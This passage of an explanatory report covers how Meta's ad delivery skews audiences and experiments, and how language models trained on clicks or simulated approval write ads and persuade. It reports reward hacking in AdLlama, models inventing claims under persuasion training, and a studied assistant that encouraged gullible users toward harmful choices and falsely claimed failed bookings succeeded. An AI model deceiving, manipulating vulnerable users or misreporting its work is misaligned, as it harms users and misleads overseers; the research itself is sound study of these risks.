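The settlement permits this. It counts showings and ignores how many people see the ad, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. It also gives small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues raise this possibility but have no evidence that Meta did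 it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on their study, adds that VRS covers only race and gender, not disability, national origin or combinations of traits.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people of each race and gender than VRS did for the same money. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to do the splitting. That would require sorting individual users by estimated race, which VRS avoids.

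Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the company would extend VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 percent of its showings went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without VRS. The correction was much weaker for job and credit ads, where Meta had no legal targets to meet, but the comparison used only one ad and three audiences, so it is thin evidence about job ads in general.

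### After the settlement

The U.S. Department of Justice, writing for both sides, told the court that the agreement would run until 27 June 2026. Public information about compliance stopped appearing long before then. The last of the five reports covers the period to August 2024, and in January 2026 the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* still listed its latest revision as January 2025.

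On 9 July 2026 Meta still required American advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Declaring an ad turns VRS on, but Meta could keep requiring declarations after dropping VRS. So it is uncertain whether Meta still runs VRS, and to what standard.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion that October. It called the effect indirect discrimination, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule or system puts one sex at a disadvantage. Both cases drew on test ads by Global Witness, a campaign group. Neither body is a court or can force Meta to change its system. Meta said it disagreed with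 the French decision.

### Why a test of two ads may not compare the ads

The process that keeps women from seeing a lumber ad can also mislead a shop that only wants to know which of its ads is better. Suppose the shoe shop tests an ad that states a price against one that emphasizes comfort, and each ad appears 10,000 times. Meta randomly assigns users to the two halves of the test. Within each half, however, its system still chooses who sees the ad, and it may show the price ad to runners and the comfort ad to office workers.

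| | Price ad | Comfort ad |
|---|---|---|
| Runners | 400 clicks in 8,000 showings (5.0%) | 120 clicks in 2,000 showings (6.0%) |
| Office workers | 20 clicks in 2,000 showings (1.0%) | 120 clicks in 8,000 showings (1.5%) |
| Total | 420 clicks (4.2%) | 240 clicks (2.4%) |

The comfort ad does better with both runners and office workers, but the price ad wins the test because Meta showed it mostly to runners, who click more. A larger test would only make the shop more confident in the wrong conclusion.

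Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this problem divergent delivery and document it in an online ad experiment. They show that it can distort the size of the measured difference between two ads and even reverse its direction. The shop can't count on correcting the result by comparing similar users. That often failed in the Facebook experiments even with detailed user data, and the shop gets little more than a breakdown by age and gender. Auditors also receive only aggregated reports, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) notes.

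Such a test can still be useful. If the shop plans to keep advertising on Meta with the same settings, Meta will still choose who sees each ad, and the test shows which combination of ad and audience gets more clicks. But the shop can't conclude that prices persuade people better than comfort does. If it puts the price in its window or in a newspaper ad because of the test, it may lose sales. Meta could solve the problem by showing both ads to random samples of users, but Braun and Schwartz argue that platforms have little incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an ad from the effect of its delivery.

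### The dispute over ads matched to personality

The problem has complicated one of the best-known studies of persuasion on Facebook. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ads work better when they suit the viewer's personality. Advertisers could not target personality directly, so the researchers targeted users by their Likes, the pages and topics they had endorsed. Earlier questionnaire data had linked some Likes to extraversion (being outgoing) and others to openness (an interest in new ideas and experiences).

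Their largest experiment advertised a beauty retailer to women in Britain. Lively ads designed for extraverts and quieter ads designed for introverts each ran for both audiences. The ads reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. A purchase was 1.54 times as likely when the ad matched the audience. If matched and mismatched ads had reached equal numbers of people, roughly 236 purchases would have come from matched ads and 154 from mismatched ones. The relative effect is large, but so few people bought anything that it amounts to about 50 extra purchases for every million people who saw a matched ad.

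The second experiment advertised a crossword app to about 84,000 people, using ads that either matched or mismatched their level of openness. Matched ads got 38 percent more clicks and 31 percent more installations than mismatched ads. In the third experiment, a game company's ads reached about 534,000 people whose Likes suggested they were introverts. A message written for introverts got about 30 percent more clicks and 20 percent more installations than the company's standard message.

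*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) objected that nobody had assigned these people to ads at random. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook chose who within each audience saw which ad. The women who saw the lively ad may have differed from those who saw the quiet one in ways that affected what they bought. Matz and colleagues replied the same year that Facebook's optimisation was "highly unlikely" to explain their results.

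The pattern in the first two experiments gives their answer some support. If Facebook's system had shown one ad to keener buyers in both audiences, that ad would have done better with both. To produce the effect by itself, the system would have had to find keener buyers for the lively ad among extraverts and for the quiet ad among introverts. But a system that predicts how each person will respond to each ad might do this, and the invisible pictures show that Facebook's system could sort people by an image before anyone had reacted to it. The objection applies more strongly to the third experiment, which had one audience and two messages, so a better selection of viewers for one message would be enough to produce the effect.

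The three experiments are good evidence that the matched campaigns sold more as Facebook delivered them. How much of the gain came from psychology is unknown and can't be determined from Facebook's reports to advertisers. Researchers who study personalised messages written by language models can avoid this problem if they assign the messages at random and make sure that everyone sees the one they were assigned.

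### Scam ads and the people who click on them

Most of these advertisers are at a disadvantage because they cannot predict who will see their ads. But a fraudster may benefit from this, because the system can find likely victims even if the fraudster does not specify what they have in common.

Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters described internal Meta documents in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (November 2025). In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in one document that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software predicted fraud with at least 95 percent certainty. It charged suspects below that threshold higher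 prices to discourage them from advertising.

The documents also acknowledge that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalises ads according to their interests. If a retired man clicks on a fake investment offer, the system's usual learning process brings him more like it, without anyone at Meta having to intend this. A click made out of greed, worry or confusion looks the same in the record as a careful buyer's, unless other data indicates that the ad was a fraud.

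The finding is also a rare plain-language description of how Meta's ad system treats a whole class of people. Knowing this would help users decide whether to click on an ad out of curiosity, but it became public only through a leak.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10 percent estimate rough and overly inclusive because it also counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent over the previous 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Those figures suggest a real effort against fraud, although the number of scams people saw may not have fallen as much as the number they reported. The figures also don't show whether a person who clicks on one scam ad is now less likely to get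 another.

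## AdLlama: a language model trained on clicks to write ads

Meta's delivery system decides who sees an ad. In November 2023 Meta also launched Text Generation, a tool that helps advertisers write ads. A bookshop, for example, can enter its own text, such as an invitation to spend the weekend with a new book, and a language model suggests other versions. The shop can use, edit or ignore them, and it can run up to five versions at once. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta retrained the model behind this tool on people's clicks to create AdLlama.

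Meta built the tool's first model by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, its general-purpose language model, to imitate rewritten ads. A version ten times larger produced the rewrites from existing ads, following common copywriting instructions such as to shorten the text, turn it into a question or show empathy. For an improved model, Meta added rewrites by hired writers. These were often better than the large model's and contained fewer invented claims, but they were less creative and less varied. In training both models to follow copywriters' advice, Meta didn't check whether the advice brought any clicks.

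### Seven million pairs of ads

To learn what readers respond to, Meta needed records of ads that differed only in their words. An older tool that lets advertisers submit several handwritten texts for the same ad provided these records. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had appeared on Facebook at least 2,000 times. They formed about 7 million pairs of texts from the same ad and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

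They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two texts into the probability that text 1 has the higher click-through rate:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A text's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance. If text 1 scores 0.4 higher, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.67), or 60 percent. If it scores 2 higher, its chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

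The researchers also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. This may be because the rate depends on much more than the words. A restaurant's ad and an estate agent's ad can get very different rates however well they are written, and comparing two texts from the same ad removes that difference.

On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, only a little better than a coin toss. But some of the recorded winners were probably the worse text. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.3 and 3.1 percent and each appears 2,000 times. The worse text will get more clicks by chance about a third of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would often disagree with the record. Results are more reliable for pairs shown many more times, and noise may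 not explain all of the reward model's errors.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference within each pair to the text. But Meta's system chose who saw each version, so the versions may have reached different kinds of people, as in the shoe shop's misleading test of price against comfort. The audit by Ali and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because it found that words affected the balance of men and women who saw an ad much less than pictures did. Even so, two audiences with the same share of women can differ in how readily they click.

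### Writing for a higher score

Meta then trained the better imitation model to rewrite advertisers' texts for higher scores, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. On average, training tries to maximise

r − β × drift − α × length.

The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers added the length penalty, weighted by α, because the model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long.

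Engineers usually estimate a text's drift as the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to write it than the starting model was. A text that has become about seven times as likely has a drift of 2. With invented weights of β = 0.1 for drift and α = 0.005 per token for length, a 40-token text with a score of 1.2 and a drift of 2 has a total of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. A 90-token text with a score of 1.4 and a drift of 3 has a total of 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.65. Training therefore favours the shorter text, even though the reward model gave it a lower score.

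Even with these penalties, the text became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, while its scores kept rising. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which training favours text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. For example, a reward model that has learned to associate "comfort" with clicks, but has never seen an ad repeat the word six times, might give such an ad an excellent score. The researchers therefore chose a version of the model from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

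### The trial with advertisers

Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 the improved imitation model. The researchers compared clicks per showing on Facebook's mobile feed. They counted only ads that the advertisers created during the trial and that were meant to prompt an action, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

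The click-through rate was 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama (about 3.3 percent, compared with about 3.1 percent) after adjustment for advertisers' earlier click-through rates, industries, budgets and other characteristics (p = 0.0296). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred.

The size of the gain is much less certain. The statistical model estimated the effect as 0.0651 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.0299. The 95 percent interval is therefore

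0.0651 ± 1.96 × 0.0299, or 0.0065 to 0.1237,

which converts to a gain of between 0.7 and 13 percent. An interval this wide may seem odd for a trial with about 640,000 ad variations. But Meta randomised advertisers, and they differed enormously in size, so a few large ones can have a strong influence on the average. Without any adjustment, the rates were 3.04 percent for the imitation model and 3.44 percent for AdLlama, a gap of 13 percent. Jiang and colleagues lead with the smaller, adjusted figure.

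Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), while the number of ads they created hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues take the increase in variations as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. The increase also gave Meta's delivery system more versions of each ad to choose from, and the system favours those that perform well. Some of the extra clicks may have come from this wider choice, even if AdLlama's average suggestion was no better.

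The two groups of advertisers were also competing for the same people's attention. Clicks per advertiser rose with AdLlama, with no clear change in how often the ads appeared. If some of the extra clicks would otherwise have gone to advertisers with the other model, the gain would shrink once everyone had AdLlama, and the trial can't show by how much.

### What the clicks taught it

AdLlama was built from the imitation model it competed against, and the two were the same size. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can learn something about getting clicks from readers' responses that it had not learned from copying rewritten ads. The trial did not include a model trained on human raters' preferences, so another kind of feedback might have worked equally well.

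Jiang and colleagues do not describe what AdLlama learned, so their paper gives advertisers no new ideas for writing ads. Their supplement covers the training data, formulas and statistical checks, but not how the writing changed or why people clicked more. The only hints are that the researchers had to correct excessive length and, later in training, repetition.

The reward model can rank two ad texts, but its scores don't show why one ranks higher. Meta's engineers could look for a reason by, for example, scoring thousands of ads with and without a price, but putting what such a model has learned into words is a separate research problem.

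AdLlama probably stayed fairly close to familiar advertising. The reward model had learned only from texts that people wrote, and AdLlama trained in a single round on old records. If AdLlama wrote a line unlike anything in those records, the reward model had little basis for predicting how readers would respond. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would let a model try new formats and keep those that work. Repeating this process would make it easier to discover a tactic that no human seller had used.

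### More clicks and the shop's profit

Clicks were a practical choice of reward because purchases are rare. An ad text shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks at a rate of 3 percent, but only 8 purchases if 0.4 percent of showings lead to one. The typical random error is about 13 percent of the click count and 35 percent of the purchase count. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, yet they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would follow if the additional visitors were as likely to buy as the others, but the trial's results don't include purchases. If AdLlama mainly attracted curious people, some shops may have paid for visits that didn't lead to purchases.

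AdLlama's text appears on Facebook only if an advertiser selects it. The training ignored this step, so text could score well even if most advertisers would reject it. The selection step also gives readers some protection, because an advertiser can reject a false claim about its products. It has less reason to reject a claim that is true but puts unfair pressure on the reader. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) uses simulated markets to examine whether training models to sell also makes them more deceptive.

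All the researchers were current or former Meta employees, and outsiders don't have the data to check their results, but they described the method in enough detail for another company to try it on its own ads. The trial compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how either performs against a good human copywriter.

### Learning from email tests

Meta chooses who sees each text, but an email sender can avoid this problem by sending two subject lines to randomly chosen halves of a mailing list. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra used the results of such tests to train language models to write subject lines. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), the models' subject lines had higher click-through rates than those written by people.

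Companies that can't run experiments may want to learn from ordinary records. Events can affect both what a company writes and how people respond, and *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* proposes a correction for this. For example, a shop may write about gifts in December, when its customers are looking for gifts anyway. A model trained on those records could overestimate how well the word "gift" sells shoes in March.

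Another approach is to train a model only on emails that did well. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, tried this with an online wine retailer, using five years of its most successful emails. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports that the model's emails performed about as well as those by human writers and cost far less, and that the company's writers each spent about three hours on an email. One group of customers received no newsletter, so the researchers could also estimate how much the emails themselves sold.

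Copying successful emails doesn't teach a model which parts made them successful. The shop's best emails may mention free delivery only because all its emails do. Comparing a winner with a loser puts more weight on what differs between them. This may help explain why the models trained on tests beat human writers, while the model trained on successful emails only matched them. But one study measured clicks on subject lines and the other tested whole emails about wine, so the contrast is only suggestive.

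### Ad writers at Alibaba and Baidu

Before AdLlama, Microsoft used reinforcement learning to write ads for Bing, as *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* describes. In his February 2026 talk *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, K. Sudhir, a marketing professor at Yale, called training on A/B test results the "standard solution" for companies that want AI to write engaging content.

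*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba, addresses the problem of unreliable pairs. Their model first writes a varied set of ads. It then learns from pairs of ads, giving more weight to a pair if the gap in click-through rate is large and the evidence for it is strong, so a narrow win after a few thousand showings has little influence. Alibaba has used the method on a large shopping platform and reports a significant increase in click-through rate.

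Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, trained a model to write ads that lead to conversions. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has about 8 billion parameters and writes ads in response to people's searches. It writes five ads for each search, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. The main reward is the predicted chance that showing an ad will lead to a click and then a conversion. Other rewards cover quality and variety, and penalties apply to the exact words that cause a problem, such as a risky claim or an overused phrase.

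Baidu reports that RELATE raised conversions per showing by 9.19 percent over an older system, while an imitation-trained model raised them by 5.25 percent. If the two figures are comparable, RELATE did about 3.7 percent better than the imitation-trained model. That model had learned partly from ads that drew many clicks. Wang and colleagues call the gain statistically significant but give no margin of error. In a blind comparison of 300 pairs of ads, human judges preferred RELATE's text in 49 percent and the imitation-trained model's in 9 percent, and rated the rest equal.

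Baidu also trained versions with different combinations of rewards. The table gives their results at the same point in training, and higher numbers are better.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per showing | Variety | Correctness, relevance and low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Length, format and predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
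| All rewards, with word-level penalties (RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but the ads became more repetitive and less accurate, relevant and safe. The full set of rewards restored their quality but cut predicted conversions by more than half. Some of that loss may not be real, because the 0.450 percent is a prediction from the same model that supplied the conversion reward. Even so, rewarding conversions alone did not produce honest and relevant ads, so Baidu had to reward those qualities separately. About 6 percent of RELATE's ads still failed Baidu's automated compliance check, compared with 17 percent for the imitation-trained model.

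Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues print examples of how the writing changed. For a search about the most effective way to lose weight, the earlier title offered a seven-day meal plan, while RELATE's title promised "Science-Backed Weight Loss". For a search about correcting short-sightedness, the earlier ad told mothers to take the problem seriously and offered a 15-minute daily method to try at home. RELATE's ad urged parents to "Seize the Critical Window" for correcting a child's vision. For a search about hair loss, RELATE's ad again appealed to science and offered hope.

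Wang and colleagues conclude that RELATE is better at combining useful information with selling. The weight-loss ad does give more practical detail, including a daily calorie range. The examples also suggest that the model may have learned to appeal to science and urgency when people are worried about their health. But there are only three examples, and the company chose them, so they can't show that this is a general strategy or that it caused the additional conversions.

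## Sales pitches trained on simulated customers

When Baidu rewarded its ad writer for predicted conversions alone, the ads became less accurate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University looked for a similar effect by training two small language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers would choose, then counting the misleading ones. They conclude that competing for sales makes models more deceptive. They have fairly good evidence that the training makes the pitches sell better, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more deceptive.

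### Twenty customers who had to buy

El and Zou split 2,048 Amazon electronics listings evenly between training and testing. For each training product, a model wrote two one-paragraph pitches, with instructions to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty simulated customers then read both pitches, commented on them and picked one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all the customers, each with a different biography. El and Zou print two of the biographies, one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and one for a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

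These customers had to buy something. They also saw only the pitches, so they could not check a claim against the original listing.

The simpler of the two training methods keeps the pitch that most customers chose, throws the other away and trains the model to reproduce the winner. This is imitation training, but the examples are the model's own and the buyers select them. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer wrote about the pitches. A comment can mention which detail appealed to the customer, which a vote can't. Training with text feedback minimises

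−log P(winning pitch) − λ × Σ log P(comment),

where the sum covers all 20 comments and λ, the weight on them, is 1.

El and Zou used Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, each with about 8 billion parameters. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so a small company could easily afford it.

### A few more misleading pitches per thousand

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on the 1,024 test products. If training had no effect, each version would make 50 percent of the sales. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked every pitch for misrepresentation three times, and the table gives the averages.

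| Model and training | Share of sales against the untrained version | Pitches flagged as misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.52% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.93% | 2.60% |

Qwen's largest rise in misrepresentation, from about 9 pitches to 15, came with almost no gain in sales. Llama sold considerably more, but its flagged pitches rose only from about 23 to 25 or 27. For both models, the method that did better against the untrained version produced slightly fewer misleading pitches than the other. The differences between methods are small, but they don't suggest that a model sells more by misleading more.

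Chance could easily explain the increases. Qwen's rise of 0.52 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.5 points, using the same calculation as for the two shoe ads. Llama's rise is smaller and depends heavily on one of the three checks. That check flagged 18 of the untrained model's pitches and 28 from the version trained with comments, while the other two checks each flagged 26 for both versions.

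El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation rose again for both models and both methods. The largest increase was for Llama trained with comments, from 2.44 to 3.58 percent. Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons across the two experiments, which suggests that the increase may be real. The comparisons are not independent, though, because both methods are compared with the same untrained version of each model.

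The checker's verdicts are also uncertain. It was instructed to judge whether a pitch recommended or justified unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as whether the pitch matched the listing. People reviewed 20 of its sales verdicts and agreed with 18. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but only 10 of the 20 pitches were honest, so a checker that wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred would probably pass such a review. That false alarm rate would be about as high as the total rate at which untrained Qwen's pitches were flagged.

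Some of the falsehoods are obvious. The untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case left out the material. After training on winning pitches, the model wrote "high-quality materials", and after training with comments it described soft, flexible silicone, which the listing doesn't mention.

Such inventions can't account for most of Llama's gain in sales, however. Training with comments added 0.32 misleading pitches per hundred. Even if each one raised the chance of a sale from 50% to 100%, they would add only 0.16 points to Llama's share, which rose by 5.93. Unless the checker missed a great many false claims, the model mostly learned to sell in some other way that El and Zou don't describe.

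### Gains and harms from different models

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. Training on winning pitches alone raised sales by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. Training with comments raised sales by 5.9 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent.

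The two figures are also on different scales. The sales figure is a rise in percentage points, from 50 to 56.3 percent of purchases, while the deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. In percentage points, the actual pairs are a 6.3-point rise in sales with a 0.13-point rise in deception, and a 5.9-point rise in sales with a 0.32-point rise in deception.

The study also covered election speeches and social media posts. For elections, the abstract combines a 4.9 percent gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation from Qwen. Its social media figures both come from Qwen. Training with comments increased Qwen's engagement by 7.5 points and raised the share of its posts with invented figures from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, the clearest harm in the study. The same training reduced Llama's share from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

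### Customers who can walk away

El and Zou also tested the pitches on real people, who compared descriptions of 49 products by untrained Llama and by the version trained with comments. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent among simulated customers. If the choices were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one test in 6,000. The evidence is weaker than that because only 38 people made all the choices, and people judging the same pair of texts tend to agree.

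It is still good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers how to write text that appeals to real ones. But the participants didn't spend any money, and like the simulated customers, they had to pick one of the two descriptions.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, examined 2,790 sales conversations between a language model and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, only 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off a sample of these conversations at several points and had a simulator write the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

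On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps too keen for people who eventually paid and 0.40 steps too keen for people who never paid. The people who never paid resisted in 25.1 percent of their real messages but in 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because it made the eventual buyers too reluctant.

After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still considering the purchase 75 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for real customers. A model trained on simulated customers may therefore learn to apply pressure that would drive real people away. El and Zou acknowledge a related limit of their own study: real users know things about the world and can punish an invented claim.

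### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

The largest study of persuasion training tested on real people concerns politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. The participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

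Researchers trained two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no clear effect on persuasion (0.26 points), but it increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The Llama models wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

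The smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, moved opinions by about 9 points with the reward model, instead of 6 without it. That made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The reward model made less difference for commercial models, increasing their effect by 0.63 points on average.

These results support El and Zou's concern about accuracy, but suggest that false claims are a by-product of making many claims. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, not all of them true. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

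Conversations in the most persuasive conditions contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0 percent inaccurate. The most persuasive conditions therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall. A seller who wants only to persuade might have little reason to prefer inaccurate claims to accurate ones, but customers would still hear more inaccurate claims.

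AdLlama also gained more from readers' responses than from imitation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with 835 people in the United States. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small gain. Further training to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03, which chance could explain. Both stages used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn in the second.

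### Why approval can reward a false claim

El and Zou told their models to stay true to the listing, but training can still reward invented details. Suppose a model writes two pitches for a watch case. One keeps to the listing, and the other adds that the case is silicone, a reasonable guess because many are. Customers like specific details, so 12 of the 20 simulated customers choose the second pitch. Training then makes everything in that pitch more likely, including the invented detail.

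The simulated customers respond the same way to the word "silicone" whether or not it accurately describes the product. The model would get the same reward for a true detail, but a listing has only so many attractive details, and the model can always invent more.

The outcome depends on whether buyers find out. Let p be the chance that a customer notices a false claim, g the approval it gains if she doesn't, and c the approval it loses if she does. Lying raises the average reward when

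(1 − p) × g > p × c, or p < g / (g + c).

If an unnoticed lie gains 10 points and a noticed one loses 40, lying gains points on average whenever customers notice fewer than one lie in five. In El and Zou's simulated shop, the customers had no listing to check. In a real shop, a customer may discover the lie when the parcel arrives, but a system that learns from clicks or purchases has already received its reward. To correct this, the training objective would have to include returns and complaints.

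A seller can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) trains models using an economic theory of selective disclosure. Suppose that 30 percent of a shop's shoes are durable, and a customer buys a pair only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being durable. She would buy nothing if she knew only the overall figure, and would buy just the durable pairs if she could identify them. The shop instead recommends every durable pair and three in seven of the others, which comes to 60 percent of its shoes. Half of the recommended pairs are durable, so she will buy any of them, even if she knows the shop's rule. The shop sells twice as many pairs as it would if she had full information, and a check for false statements would not detect the tactic.

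Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to change the opinions of simulated listeners, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models. The improvement held when other models played the listeners.

### Assistants that singled out gullible users

Every customer got the same silicone claim. A system that knows something about each customer can also learn whom to deceive, as an early simulation showed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chat assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on the rated conversations.

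In one setting, users asked for help with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some were gullible or overdependent on the assistant and approved when it encouraged them to give in, while others were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage those users and still advise the rest properly, which earned more approval than treating everyone the same way could.

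This pattern is hard to spot from outside. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would include only one gullible user on average. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training. When asked to write out its thinking before answering, the assistant almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a regulator who asked such a system to explain its decisions could be falsely reassured.

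In another setting, users wanted to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to disapprove when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The users were simulated and the model was small even for 2024, so these results show a mechanism but don't measure how today's assistants behave. Newer models can still develop similar habits. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models to play prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how much they increased a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

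After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house, a task they had never trained on. The effect is much stronger than in El and Zou's shop, possibly because their study used a single round of training on winning pitches, which is a milder form of optimisation.

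Many of the invented claims were not deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the claims they had invented were true, and found that training had made the models worse at recognising inventions. The models also learned to urge jurors to update their beliefs, which may work better on another language model than on a person.

### What reduced the deception

Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful advice, though they improved the model's scores on standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant learned to avoid disapproval more subtly by talking users out of booking, for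 instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Wei and colleagues told the model which kinds of persuasion were acceptable, trained it on a few honest examples and subtracted points from its reward for misleading tactics. Together, these measures balanced persuasion and honesty better than any one of them alone. Teaching the model to recognise invented claims did not reliably make it more honest, presumably because it could still earn a reward for using them.

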